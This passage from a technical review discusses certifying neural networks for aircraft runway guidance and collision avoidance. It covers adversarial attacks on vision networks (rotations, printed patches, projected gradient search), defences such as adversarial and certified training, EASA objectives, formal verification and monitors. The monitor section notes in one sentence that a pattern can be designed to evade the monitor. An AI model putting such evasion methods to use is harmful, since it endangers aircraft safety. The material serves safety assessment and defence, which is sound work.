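The rise is small, but the network was tested on the same attacks it was trained on. The result doesn't show how it would perform against a different method or a change designed specifically to defeat this defence. Even without an attack, the error is far too large for landing.

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (August 2026), Theau and Ducoffe tested a network that finds the runway's four corners, together with the calculation that derives the aircraft's position from them. They rotated the image, as happens when an aircraft banks, and changed its contrast, rather than changing individual pixels. They consider roll angles of up to 5 degrees normal in crosswind and light turbulence, and 30 degrees the practical limit for airliners.

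They compared several ways to find the most harmful angle for each of 100 images. The standard attack follows the gradient, as pixel attacks do, and it often found smaller errors than trying random angles. A gradient search climbs to the nearest peak in the error and stops, even if a much higher peak lies ten degrees away. Random sampling works well here because there are only one or two numbers to search, but it is almost useless for thousands of separate pixels. If 5% of the angles are dangerous, 59 random tries have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

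Theau and Ducoffe blame the uneven error curve rather than the substitute position calculation they needed to obtain gradients. Their evidence is mixed. The substitute's median error on the network's own corners was 6.8%, close to the original's 5.9%, but a few very large errors, which are the ones a worst-case search depends on, raised its average error to 58.6%.

They recommend a third method, which divides the range of angles and contrasts into boxes and concentrates on the most promising ones. Within ten rounds, it narrowed the area under consideration by over 80%. This doesn't prove that the area it set aside is safe, because the method can return to a box it passed over earlier and is guaranteed to find the worst case only in the limit of unlimited rounds. The guarantee also holds only if the network keeps selecting the same object as the runway. If a rotation makes it select a road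 instead, the position can jump suddenly, which is one of the most dangerous failures.

Their definition of failure is also very lenient. They count an estimated position as safe if it is within 1,000 metres of the true one, although the landing data include aircraft only 280 metres from the threshold. The survival rates therefore aren't evidence that such a system is safe to use for landing.

### Physical tests

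To work in the physical world, an adversarial pattern that fools a network on a digital image must still do so after printing, at a distance, in changing light and after the camera's processing. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes attacks on aerial images as harder than attacks at ground level because of greater distances, large changes in apparent size, different viewing angles and weather. It also cites a finding that a pattern's effect can depend strongly on the camera.

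The physical evidence is mixed and mostly concerns cameras that view vehicles from above. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found that printed patterns failed completely, neither hiding objects nor creating false ones, and concluded that such attacks don't seem to be an immediate threat to safety-critical systems. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reported physical experiments in which patterns did deceive detectors, including patterns placed beside the target rather than on it. These experiments used scaled-down scenes, which avoided some of the difficulties of distance. The paper also reported drops in average precision of up to 88% in digital tests.

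More recent work concentrates on defences. *ARMOR* (2026) trains a vehicle detector for a fixed camera above a street to resist printed patterns attached to car roofs. It tests the defence against an attacker who knows the trained weights and the defence method, a much stricter test than Li and colleagues applied. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) trains a detector to recognise the adversarial pattern as well as the target. This made attacks on object tracking less successful, including attacks adapted to the defence, but the flights were simulated.

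None of these physical tests involved a runway or taxiing network. During an approach, an aircraft's camera views the runway at a shallow angle, and any pattern on the ground grows rapidly in the image in the last few seconds. Results from an overhead camera at a nearly constant height provide little evidence about that case.

### Natural disturbances or deliberate attacks

Some engineers think natural disturbances matter more than attackers for most aircraft functions. Sun, rain and dirt affect many flights, while an attacker has to prepare a pattern and place it near a guarded runway, and the pattern may not work. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks* also cites the argument that simpler attacks exist. A vandal can cover a road sign with a bag instead of designing a sticker to fool a camera. Similarly, someone who can reach the runway could cover its markings.

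An attacker chooses the time and place of an attack, and every aircraft with the same frozen weights has the same weakness, so an attack that works once may work on a whole fleet. Comparing average failure rates misses this because it treats attacks as random events. Suppose low sun affects one landing in 100 and causes a wrong centreline in one of every 1,000 of those, or one landing in 100,000. By this measure, attacks on one landing in 10 million would cause a hundred times fewer failures, even if they always succeeded.

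Attacks may also coincide with other failures. Theau and Ducoffe describe camera-based landing as a backup for when satellite or radio guidance is poor, missing or jammed. If someone is jamming the signals, an attacker is already present when the aircraft starts to rely on the camera.

AVSI takes attacks seriously because a system that is highly sensitive to small changes is unsafe whether an attacker or nature causes them. On this view, a worst-case search is useful even if nobody ever attacks, because it can find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

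The reply is convincing only if the search covers changes that nature can produce. In the digit experiment, the network looked fairly robust to random changes but had almost no robustness to deliberately chosen ones, so the second result would poorly predict how it handles sensor noise. Searching over roll, contrast, sun angle and shadows is much more informative, because an aircraft can encounter any combination the search finds. For the runway camera, that search should probably come first, followed by one over printed patterns of a realistic size.

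Vidot's Airbus-sponsored thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), uses PAC-Bayes bounds (see the section on overfitting) to limit the average error over many random disturbances. This guarantee is less strict than a worst-case one and applies to a vote among many models. It suits natural noise but gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the most harmful disturbance.

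### Adversarial training step by step

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most harmful version of each image within a set limit. Flinkow and colleagues write the aim as

min_θ E [ max_{x′ within ε of x} L(x′, y; f_θ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label and ε for the most that any pixel may change. The inner part looks for the altered image x′ with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The usual method for the inner search is projected gradient descent:

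1. The software starts from the training image and adds a small random change within the limit.
2. It runs a forward and a backward pass, but calculates how the loss changes with each pixel instead of with each weight.
3. It moves every pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. It moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to the limit, and any brightness outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. This is the projection.
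5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often ten times.
6. It updates the weights in the normal way, using the altered image and the original label.

For a pixel with a brightness of 0.50 and a limit of 0.03, the allowed range is 0.47 to 0.53. If the pixel starts at 0.52 and the step is 0.01, the first step takes it to 0.53. A second step in the same direction would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

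With ten inner steps, each weight update needs eleven forward and backward passes, ten for the steps and one for the update itself. Ordinary training needs only one, so a two-day run would take about three weeks. More thorough searches need more passes. For the digits, Flinkow and colleagues used 20 steps and 30 random restarts, which could mean up to 600 passes for each update.

Step 6 relies on the correct answer staying the same. That is reasonable for a faint change to a runway picture, but not always for the collision network. Changing the distance to an intruder can change the correct advisory, in which case the developer would have to look up a new label in the table.

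The inner search can also miss the worst change. The network then learns to resist the changes that the search finds, and harmful changes may become harder to find without the network becoming safer. For roll angles, where gradient search did badly, a developer could try ten random angles for each image and train on the worst one. Choosing that angle takes only ten forward passes and no gradients.

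### What adversarial training costs and what it misses

In the runway example with faint clues, relying on the markings raises accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 95% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 99.9% to 95%. Flinkow and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained the digit network to keep its outputs steady. The share of images that met the limit under attack rose from 0.5% to 92.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0%, so ordinary mistakes more than quadrupled. A developer who uses this method on a runway camera has to decide whether protection against rare attacks is worth a higher error rate on every flight.

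AVSI calls it "relatively trivial" to train a robust network when the output is a continuous number, such as the distance from the centreline. The developer limits how steeply the output can change with the input:

|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the change to the input and K is the limit. But AVSI also points out that a network with K = 0 would ignore its input altogether, and this makes the task less trivial than it sounds. Suppose moving the aircraft sideways by one metre changes the camera picture by a distance of 2, using the pixel distance defined earlier for generated images. The network can't follow the movement unless K is at least 0.5. Any other change of the same size, such as a shadow, is then still allowed to shift the estimated position by a metre.

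Adversarial training is also prone to a form of overfitting called robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through training and then falls by several percentage points, while accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise. Ordinary test accuracy may keep improving meanwhile, so a developer who watches only that measure will stop too late. The remedy is early stopping based on accuracy on attacked validation images.

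Protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. A network trained to resist changes of 0.01 in every pixel has not been trained on a printed pattern that changes a few pixels by 0.5, or on a picture rotated by ten degrees. A developer could include all three in training, but this takes longer and can reduce the protection against each. Flinkow and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even different mathematical definitions of robustness to the same pixel changes do not imply one another.

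Adversarial training still leaves networks vulnerable on public benchmarks. The most common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, and allows changes of up to about 0.03 per pixel. In 2024, the best published networks classified about 74% of the images correctly under a standard set of attacks, compared with about 94% without any attack. Runway images are larger and the task is different, so a developer can't use these figures as an estimate for an aircraft.

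A better benchmark score may not mean better protection in service. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, finds that common robustness measures are poor indicators of how networks perform under real attacks. Meyers also finds that attackers can often produce harmful inputs with few resources, which gives them an advantage over defenders, who have to commit resources to retraining.

### Training for provable bounds

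Certified training replaces the search for a harmful input with a calculation that covers every allowed input. The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one input x measures where the centreline appears in the picture, with 1 as the middle, and the output should be x − 1. The input is 1, and an attacker can change it by up to 0.1, so x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A network with two hidden units could do the calculation as follows:

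- The first unit gives max(0, 2x − 1), which lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- The second unit gives max(0, x), which lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
- The output is the first minus the second, so its interval runs from 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 to 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

The true output ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1. The interval is three times too wide because the calculation combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, although no single x produces both. If the safe limit were 0.2, this network would be safe, but the calculation could not prove it. The overestimate also grows with each layer. If each of five layers made the interval three times too wide, the final interval would be 243 times too wide.

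Another network computes the same function with max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x). Both units lie between 0 and 0.1, so their difference is bounded between −0.1 and 0.1, and these bounds are exact. Ordinary training does not favour either network, since both give the right answer at x = 1. Interval training calculates the loss at the worst end of the interval, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for the first network and 0.1² = 0.01 for the second. Interval training therefore favours weights that make the proof possible as well as weights that make the network robust.

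Each pass tracks two numbers per unit, so the method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training rather than eleven times as much. However, it loses more accuracy, because many good networks have loose intervals and training excludes them. By 2024, the best methods of this kind could prove the right answer for only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images with the same limit as before.

The proof covers every change within the limit to each image the developer checks, regardless of attacker or method, but it doesn't cover other images. AVSI notes the same limitation in a related technique by Wong and Kolter, which works for a finite number of examples. In flight, the system could calculate an interval for each new image, but this would show only how far a small change could move the output, not whether the output was correct. The interval could be narrow even if the network placed the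 centreline five metres too far left.

For the collision network, a developer can calculate an interval for each box of inputs, as in the check described earlier, so the proof can cover every encounter. A camera network has far too many inputs for this method.

### Putting a safety property into the loss

The methods so far all require the output to stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Many safety requirements have a different form. For example, the collision network should not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is very close, but any of the four turns might be acceptable. Property-driven training adds a requirement like this to the loss. Flinkow and colleagues minimise

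λ × ordinary loss + (1 − λ) × the largest violation found within the stated inputs

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The stated inputs form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the software searches the box for violations with the same kind of projected search as before. The box can cover a whole class of encounters instead of a small region around one training example.

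To calculate a violation, the software has to convert a logical statement into a number that is zero when the statement is true. For example, "a is at least b" can be written as max(0, b − a). For "or", the software can multiply the numbers, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. Suppose at least one turn must score as high as "clear of conflict", which scores 10.0, and the turns score 9.8, 9.5, 9.0 and 8.0. The shortfalls are 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, and their product is 0.2. Raising any one turn's score to 10.0 reduces the product to zero, so training can meet the requirement with whichever turn best fits the data.

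Flinkow and colleagues trained a small controller for a gliding drone that steers by shifting its centre of mass. They did not train a collision-avoidance network, because the ACAS Xu data are not public. The table compares ordinary training with one version of their method. "Under attack" is the share of tests in which the property held even for the worst input the search found.

| Property | Ordinary training, random inputs | Ordinary training, under attack | Property training, under attack | Increase in ordinary error |
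|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the path | 97% | 34% | 98% | 1.8 times |
| Steer moderately when close to the path | 23% | 0% | 95% | 2.9 times |
| Pitch up when close above the path and diving fast | 0% | 0% | 95% | 3.4 times |
| Change the output only gradually | 58% | 0% | 72% | 5.1 times |

With property training, all four properties held for every random input. But the percentages all look like multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each test used only 64 starting points. Even if all 64 succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 5%.

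In the third row, ordinary training matched the data closely, yet the controller broke the pitch-up rule at every random input. Either the data contain few fast dives close to the path, or they contradict the rule. In the first case, the extra loss adds information the data lack. In the second, it forces a compromise between the data and the rule, which can't both be right, and an engineer should find out which is wrong before training.

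It is also easy to misstate the property. One published ACAS Xu requirement is that "Clear of conflict" must never be the worst-ranked advisory when an intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flying no faster than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Flinkow and colleagues translate this into a box but list the 60 feet per second among the lower limits instead of the upper ones. Read literally, the box covers intruders faster than 60 feet per second and leaves out the slow ones that the requirement describes. A network trained on it could score well without meeting the real requirement, so a developer should have somebody else review the box as carefully as the training data.

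Boxes also can't express limits that depend on another input, such as "above the path", because the path's height depends on how far along it the drone is. The method searches the whole box but can miss violations, so Flinkow and colleagues say it provides "(almost) no formal guarantees". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes interval and other certified training as giving stronger guarantees, but usually for a narrower range of properties.

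Property-driven training therefore mainly makes a network more likely to pass a later proof. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) uses the same formula for training and proof, so the developer cannot train for one property and prove another. If the formula itself is wrong, however, the proof would confirm the wrong property. HorizontalCAS would be a good test of the method on a collision-avoidance network, because its tables are public and small enough to check at every grid point whether the added property made the advice worse.

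## Deciding whether the trained network is acceptable

An assessor receives a frozen network and records of its data, training and tests, and must decide whether that evidence is enough to approve the network for flight. Because nobody can interpret the weights, the decision depends on how the developer built the network, what the tests and proofs cover, and what protects the aircraft when the network is wrong.

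### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to the design of individual items, and the right side runs back up through tests of each item to tests of the whole. EASA's concept paper on machine learning adds a second V for the learned part, which turns the drawing into a W:

1. **Requirements.** The developer writes down what the network must do, its operational design domain and the quality its data must have.
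2. **Data.** The developer collects, labels and prepares the data, splits them into three sets and checks them against the requirements.
3. **Learning plan.** The developer chooses the architecture, the loss and the method for setting the starting weights, and decides what results will be acceptable.
4. **Training.** The developer trains the network and compares versions on the validation set.
5. **Learning verification.** The developer runs the trained network on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
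6. **Implementation.** The developer converts the frozen network into software or hardware for the aircraft.
7. **Verification of the converted network.** The developer repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness.
8. **Check of the checks.** The developer confirms that the data covered the whole domain and that no test is missing.
9. **Requirements verification.** The developer tests the complete system by conventional methods.

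The second round of tests is necessary because the conversion can change the network's answers. After a poor result at step 5, the developer may have to return to the data or the learning plan. EASA warns that going back may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one.

### Which objectives bear on which hazard

EASA numbers its objectives by activity: DA for requirements, DM for data, LM for learning and IMP for implementation. It does not sort them by training hazard, so the table below gives one possible mapping of objectives to hazards.

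| Training hazard | Main objectives | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | DA-04, DM-01, DM-07, DM-08 | Where the data came from, and that they cover the domain in realistic proportions |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | LM-02, LM-05, LM-07, LM-11 | Planned activation functions and starting weights, training curves, and similar results when training is repeated with small changes |
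| Overfitting | DM-06, LM-04, LM-08, LM-09, LM-14 | Separate data sets, a limit on the generalisation gap, and test results that respect it |
| Adversarial vulnerability | LM-12, LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10 | Steady outputs under ordinary noise, and acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions |

To check that the data are complete (DM-07), EASA suggests counting the examples in each part of the domain, as Balduzzi and colleagues did with their boxes, or plotting the data in two or three dimensions and looking for gaps. Box counts reveal a collapsed image generator only if the condition it dropped is one of those used to define the boxes. If the boxes are defined by the aircraft's position but not the state of the runway surface, 18,000 images of dry runways can fill every box. EASA's preference for a test set of real data where possible, supplemented by synthetic data, is a better safeguard against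 a collapsed generator.

The generator is a development tool. In its September conference paper, EASA says a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A developer who uses generated images without checking them would have to qualify the generator.

LM-05 requires training records that include curves for the loss and the error, but EASA does not mention gradients. The loss curve alone may not reveal vanishing gradients, so an assessor should also ask for the gradient log described earlier. LM-11 is more likely than LM-05 to expose the problem, because it requires the developer to study what happens when the starting weights, the training examples or the labels change.

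LM-08 is poor at detecting overfitting. It calls for the network's bias and variance, and EASA's suggested method measures both from errors on the training data. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no error there and would pass easily. Overfitting therefore has to be caught on the test set, through LM-09 and LM-14. LM-04 calls for a numerical limit on the generalisation gap, but the theoretical limits are so loose that EASA lets developers derive one from a large test set instead.

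Objective LM-13 explicitly includes adversarial test cases. The matching objective for the converted network, IMP-10, mentions extreme conditions and unfamiliar inputs but not adversarial inputs. An attack might work on the converted network and fail on the original, so the assessor should ask for adversarial tests on both networks.

LM-16 calls for performance results that cover every pair of domain parameters. In the earlier example with 600 combinations of weather, time of day and airport, 150 well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Those tests would include wet weather at dusk for at least one airport, and wet weather at every airport, but they might miss wet weather at dusk at the one airport where glare hides the centreline.

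The collision network does not fit these objectives well, because EASA wants no test example to appear in the training data for safety-related applications, and the network trains on its whole table. The nearest case in the concept paper is a surrogate model, which imitates a more exact but slower one. Its test data may come entirely from the more exact model, and the developer must document how accurate that model is (SU-01), but the other objectives still apply. A developer would have to persuade EASA that checking every grid point is better evidence than testing on a separate sample.

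### How much of this evidence exists

In 2024, Bello and colleagues looked for such evidence in published work on YOLOv8, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects in images. They entered what they found in a table of EASA's steps. The rows on speed, accuracy and image preparation were easy to fill. One project, for example, had randomly split its images into 992 for training, 124 for validation and 124 for testing.

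Most of the rows relevant to the training hazards stayed empty. There was no entry for data completeness, generalisation bounds or robustness in adverse conditions. Five of the six stability rows were blank: extreme cases, replaced training examples, added noise, wrong labels and sensitivity to training settings. The sixth, on random starting weights, recorded only that users can switch randomness on or off. The rows for repeating the stability and robustness tests after conversion were also blank.

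Bello and colleagues drew the filled rows from many projects with different data, so even those rows do not describe one tested network. No single project filled more than five entries. A blank does not prove that nobody has done the work, because Bello and colleagues do not describe a systematic search, and other researchers have attacked YOLO detectors with printed patterns. YOLOv8 is also a general-purpose network that its developers never intended to certify. The table is better evidence of what researchers usually publish than of what an aircraft manufacturer could produce.

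### Where the rules stand

The objectives above come from Issue 02 of the concept paper, which EASA published in March 2024. The paper is guidance rather than law, though EASA can apply it to an individual certification project. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. EASA will not accept networks that keep learning in service. It limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, to the equivalent of assurance level D, partly because generalisation is harder to demonstrate without labels.

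A system that steers the aircraft using a runway camera, with no pilot able to intervene, probably belongs to Level 3 (advanced automation), which Issue 02 does not cover. EASA (2026) added Level 3 and reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, released in June, and took comments until 12 August.

Binding rules are further away. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal is meant to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares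 for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs to 2027.

The US FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Bello and colleagues describe it as combining familiar methods, such as configuration management, with new techniques for deep learning. The roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It sets out a direction but does not give assessors criteria for passing a system.

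ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, should provide the technical detail on both sides of the Atlantic. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition is intended for supervised learning with models frozen before service. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

### What a formal proof covers

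Tests check only a sample of a network's inputs, whereas a formal proof covers a whole region of them, including the values between grid points. The developer specifies the region and a property that must hold there, for example that the collision network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, dead ahead and approaching. A solver program then either finds an input in the region that breaks the property, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

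The solver treats the inputs as unknowns. Each weighted sum becomes a linear equation, and each ReLU unit has two cases, on and off. Once the solver fixes the case for every unit, the network is linear and easy to check.

A solver can prove a tighter bound for the network in the earlier interval example, which computed max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, x) for x between 0.9 and 1.1. The intervals guaranteed only that the output stayed within 0.3 of zero. A solver can establish that both units are always on in this range, so the output is (2x − 1) − x = x − 1. This stays within 0.1 of zero, so the network meets the limit of 0.2.

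Verification can take a long time because there are so many cases. Each HorizontalCAS network has 125 hidden units, each of which can be on or off, so there are 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷, combinations. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. They used it on ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each, and some properties still took more than a day to check. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, handles more kinds of layer and can divide the work among processors.

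In practice, the amount of computation needed depends largely on how many units could be either on or off within the region. With 20 undecided units there are about a million cases, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Small regions leave fewer units undecided, so solvers can often prove a property for tiny changes to one image but not for all images of runways. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but "limited to local evaluations" at present.

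A proof about single advisories also gives little assurance about a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran followed two aircraft through a series of advisories and found starting positions from which the networks led to a collision, even when the sensors were perfect, every advisory was obeyed immediately and the intruder flew straight.

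How much a proof reveals about the training hazards depends on the property:

- **Mode collapse:** A solver can show that the collision network never advises "weak right" anywhere in a region where it should. It cannot discover that the camera's training data lacked wet runways, because nobody can define "wet runway" as a range of pixel values.
- **Vanishing gradients:** A network that gives the same output for every input passes any proof that its output is steady. The developer also needs a property that requires the output to change, for example when the aircraft moves sideways.
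- **Overfitting:** The table supplies the right advisories for the collision network, so a proof can expose wrong ones. For a new runway image there is no stated right answer to prove.
- **Adversarial vulnerability:** A proof rules out every attack inside the stated region. A printed pattern may lie far outside a region defined by small changes to each pixel.

Solvers usually assume more exact arithmetic than an aircraft computer uses. A property that holds by a very small margin could fail in flight because of rounding, so the proof should cover the weights and number format that the aircraft will use.

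### Protection in flight

Bello and colleagues list real-time monitoring and conventional backups as ways to reduce the risk that remains after testing. They add that these measures cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

A monitor can detect unfamiliar images by checking the values in one of the network's hidden layers. The developer records these values for the training images and calculates their average and spread. In flight, the monitor rejects an image if its values lie too far from that average. If the training data contained only midday images, a good monitor would reject many dusk images, so it gives some protection against mode collapse. It gives less protection against overfitting, because the network can give a wrong answer for a new runway even when the hidden-layer values are close to the average. An attacker who knows the monitor can also design a pattern that passes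 its check and still causes the network to give a wrong answer.

The limit has to balance missed faults against false alarms. If 99% of ordinary frames pass, a camera running at six frames a second produces a false rejection about every 17 seconds. Waiting for several rejections in a row prevents most of these false alarms but delays detecting real faults. An aircraft that has just touched down at 60 metres per second with a heading error of 3 degrees drifts sideways by about 3 metres every second, so a monitor that waits three seconds could allow a drift of more than 9 metres.

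An independent conventional channel can catch errors that the network cannot detect itself. For the runway camera, this channel could compare a satellite position with a map of the runway. If the satellite position can be wrong by 3 metres, the comparison cannot reliably detect a network error of 2 metres. The comparison is also unavailable when someone is jamming the satellite signals. Inertial sensors need no outside signal and drift little during a landing roll. They can catch a sudden jump in the network's position estimate, but not an error present from the start.

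Detection also helps only if something else can steer or stop the aircraft. If a warning comes during an approach, the aircraft can climb away, but late in the landing roll it no longer can.

Adding a second network is less effective than it looks. Suppose two networks are each wrong on one landing in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one in a million. Now suppose all the errors occur in low sun, which affects one landing in 100, and each network fails on a tenth of those landings. Each still fails on one landing in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Even this assumes that their errors are independent once the sun is low. Networks trained on the same images learn from data with the same gaps and wrong labels, so they will probably fail together more often.

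Conventional software has a similar problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million test inputs. Several programs failed on the same input much more often than independent errors would explain. Using a different architecture for the second network changes even less than using a different programmer, because both networks learn from the same data. A second network with an infrared camera and its own training data would be a better choice, although snow could still hide the markings from both cameras.

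### An acceptance record for the runway camera

The record below is for a network that uses a camera to guide an aircraft after touchdown, with no pilot to correct it. The operational design domain covers six combinations of dry or wet runway and day, dusk or night. A failure is a centreline error of more than 2 metres that lasts longer than a second. The design allows the network one failure in 1,000 landings and relies on a separate monitor to catch it. All the thresholds are illustrative, and no regulator has set them.

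| Hazard | Evidence required | Pass condition | What reopens approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | Counts of real and generated images for each combination; independent review of the generated images; a test set of real images only | Real images from at least 30 landings in every combination; error in the worst combination no more than twice that in the best | A new image generator; a condition added to the domain |
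| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Loss curves; gradient sizes before clipping; five repeat trainings | No unexplained alarms; every repeat within 10% of the chosen network's error; in every combination, less than a quarter of the error from always giving the average answer | Retraining; a new loss, activation function or version of the training software |
| Overfitting | Tests by an independent team at airports absent from the training data | No failures in 3,000 landings at 50 or more airports | Retraining; a design change made in response to these tests |
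| Adversarial vulnerability | Worst-case searches over roll, contrast, sun angle and shadow; searches over printed patterns by a team that has the weights | No failure that the monitor misses in 10,000 searches per combination | Retraining; a new camera; a newly published attack that works on this network |
| Any of the four, after compression | The same test images run through the original network and the aircraft's computer; repeated adversarial searches | No position differs by more than 0.1 metres; error rises by no more than 5% in any combination; the searches still pass | A new processor, compiler or number format |

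Some of these conditions provide less assurance than they appear to. If the network's failures depend on the airport, it could pass at 50 airports and still plausibly fail at up to 6% of new ones. The developer could limit the domain to the tested airports, but would then have to reopen the approval to add another. Five successful repeat trainings cannot rule out that the training procedure collapses almost half the time. The adversarial searches cannot show that no harmful pattern exists.

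EASA lets a developer reuse evidence that a change does not affect, whereas Bello and colleagues would repeat the whole qualification after any change. For a new airport, the developer must again meet most of the data objectives, the training and testing objectives from LM-04 onwards, and nearly all of the implementation objectives. For a new processor, the developer can reuse the training evidence but must meet the implementation objectives again. The final completeness checks, DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12, apply after every change.

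EASA's list of changes does not include retraining for the same domain, for example after someone corrects 200 labels. The corrected labels need checking under DM-02 and DM-07. Because retraining can change every weight, the developer should then repeat the work from LM-04 onwards, including the tests of the converted network. The developer can reuse the old test set only if its results did not prompt the correction.

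Compression is harder to classify. EASA treats pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely, as changes that may alter behaviour, so under LM-06 the developer assesses them as part of training. But EASA also lists the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, among the changes allowed during implementation if behaviour stays the same. Converting 32-bit weights to 8 bits could count as either. The assessor should decide by measuring the effect separately for each condition, because an overall average can again hide a large loss of accuracy at night.

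The assessor may also need to reopen the approval when the network has not changed. An airport can resurface its runway or replace its lights, making the images differ from those in the training data. EASA recommends checking recorded flight data for such drift. For this camera, the operator could report every rejected image and every disagreement with the inertial sensors, and the assessor could reopen the approval if either affected more than 1% of landings in a month.
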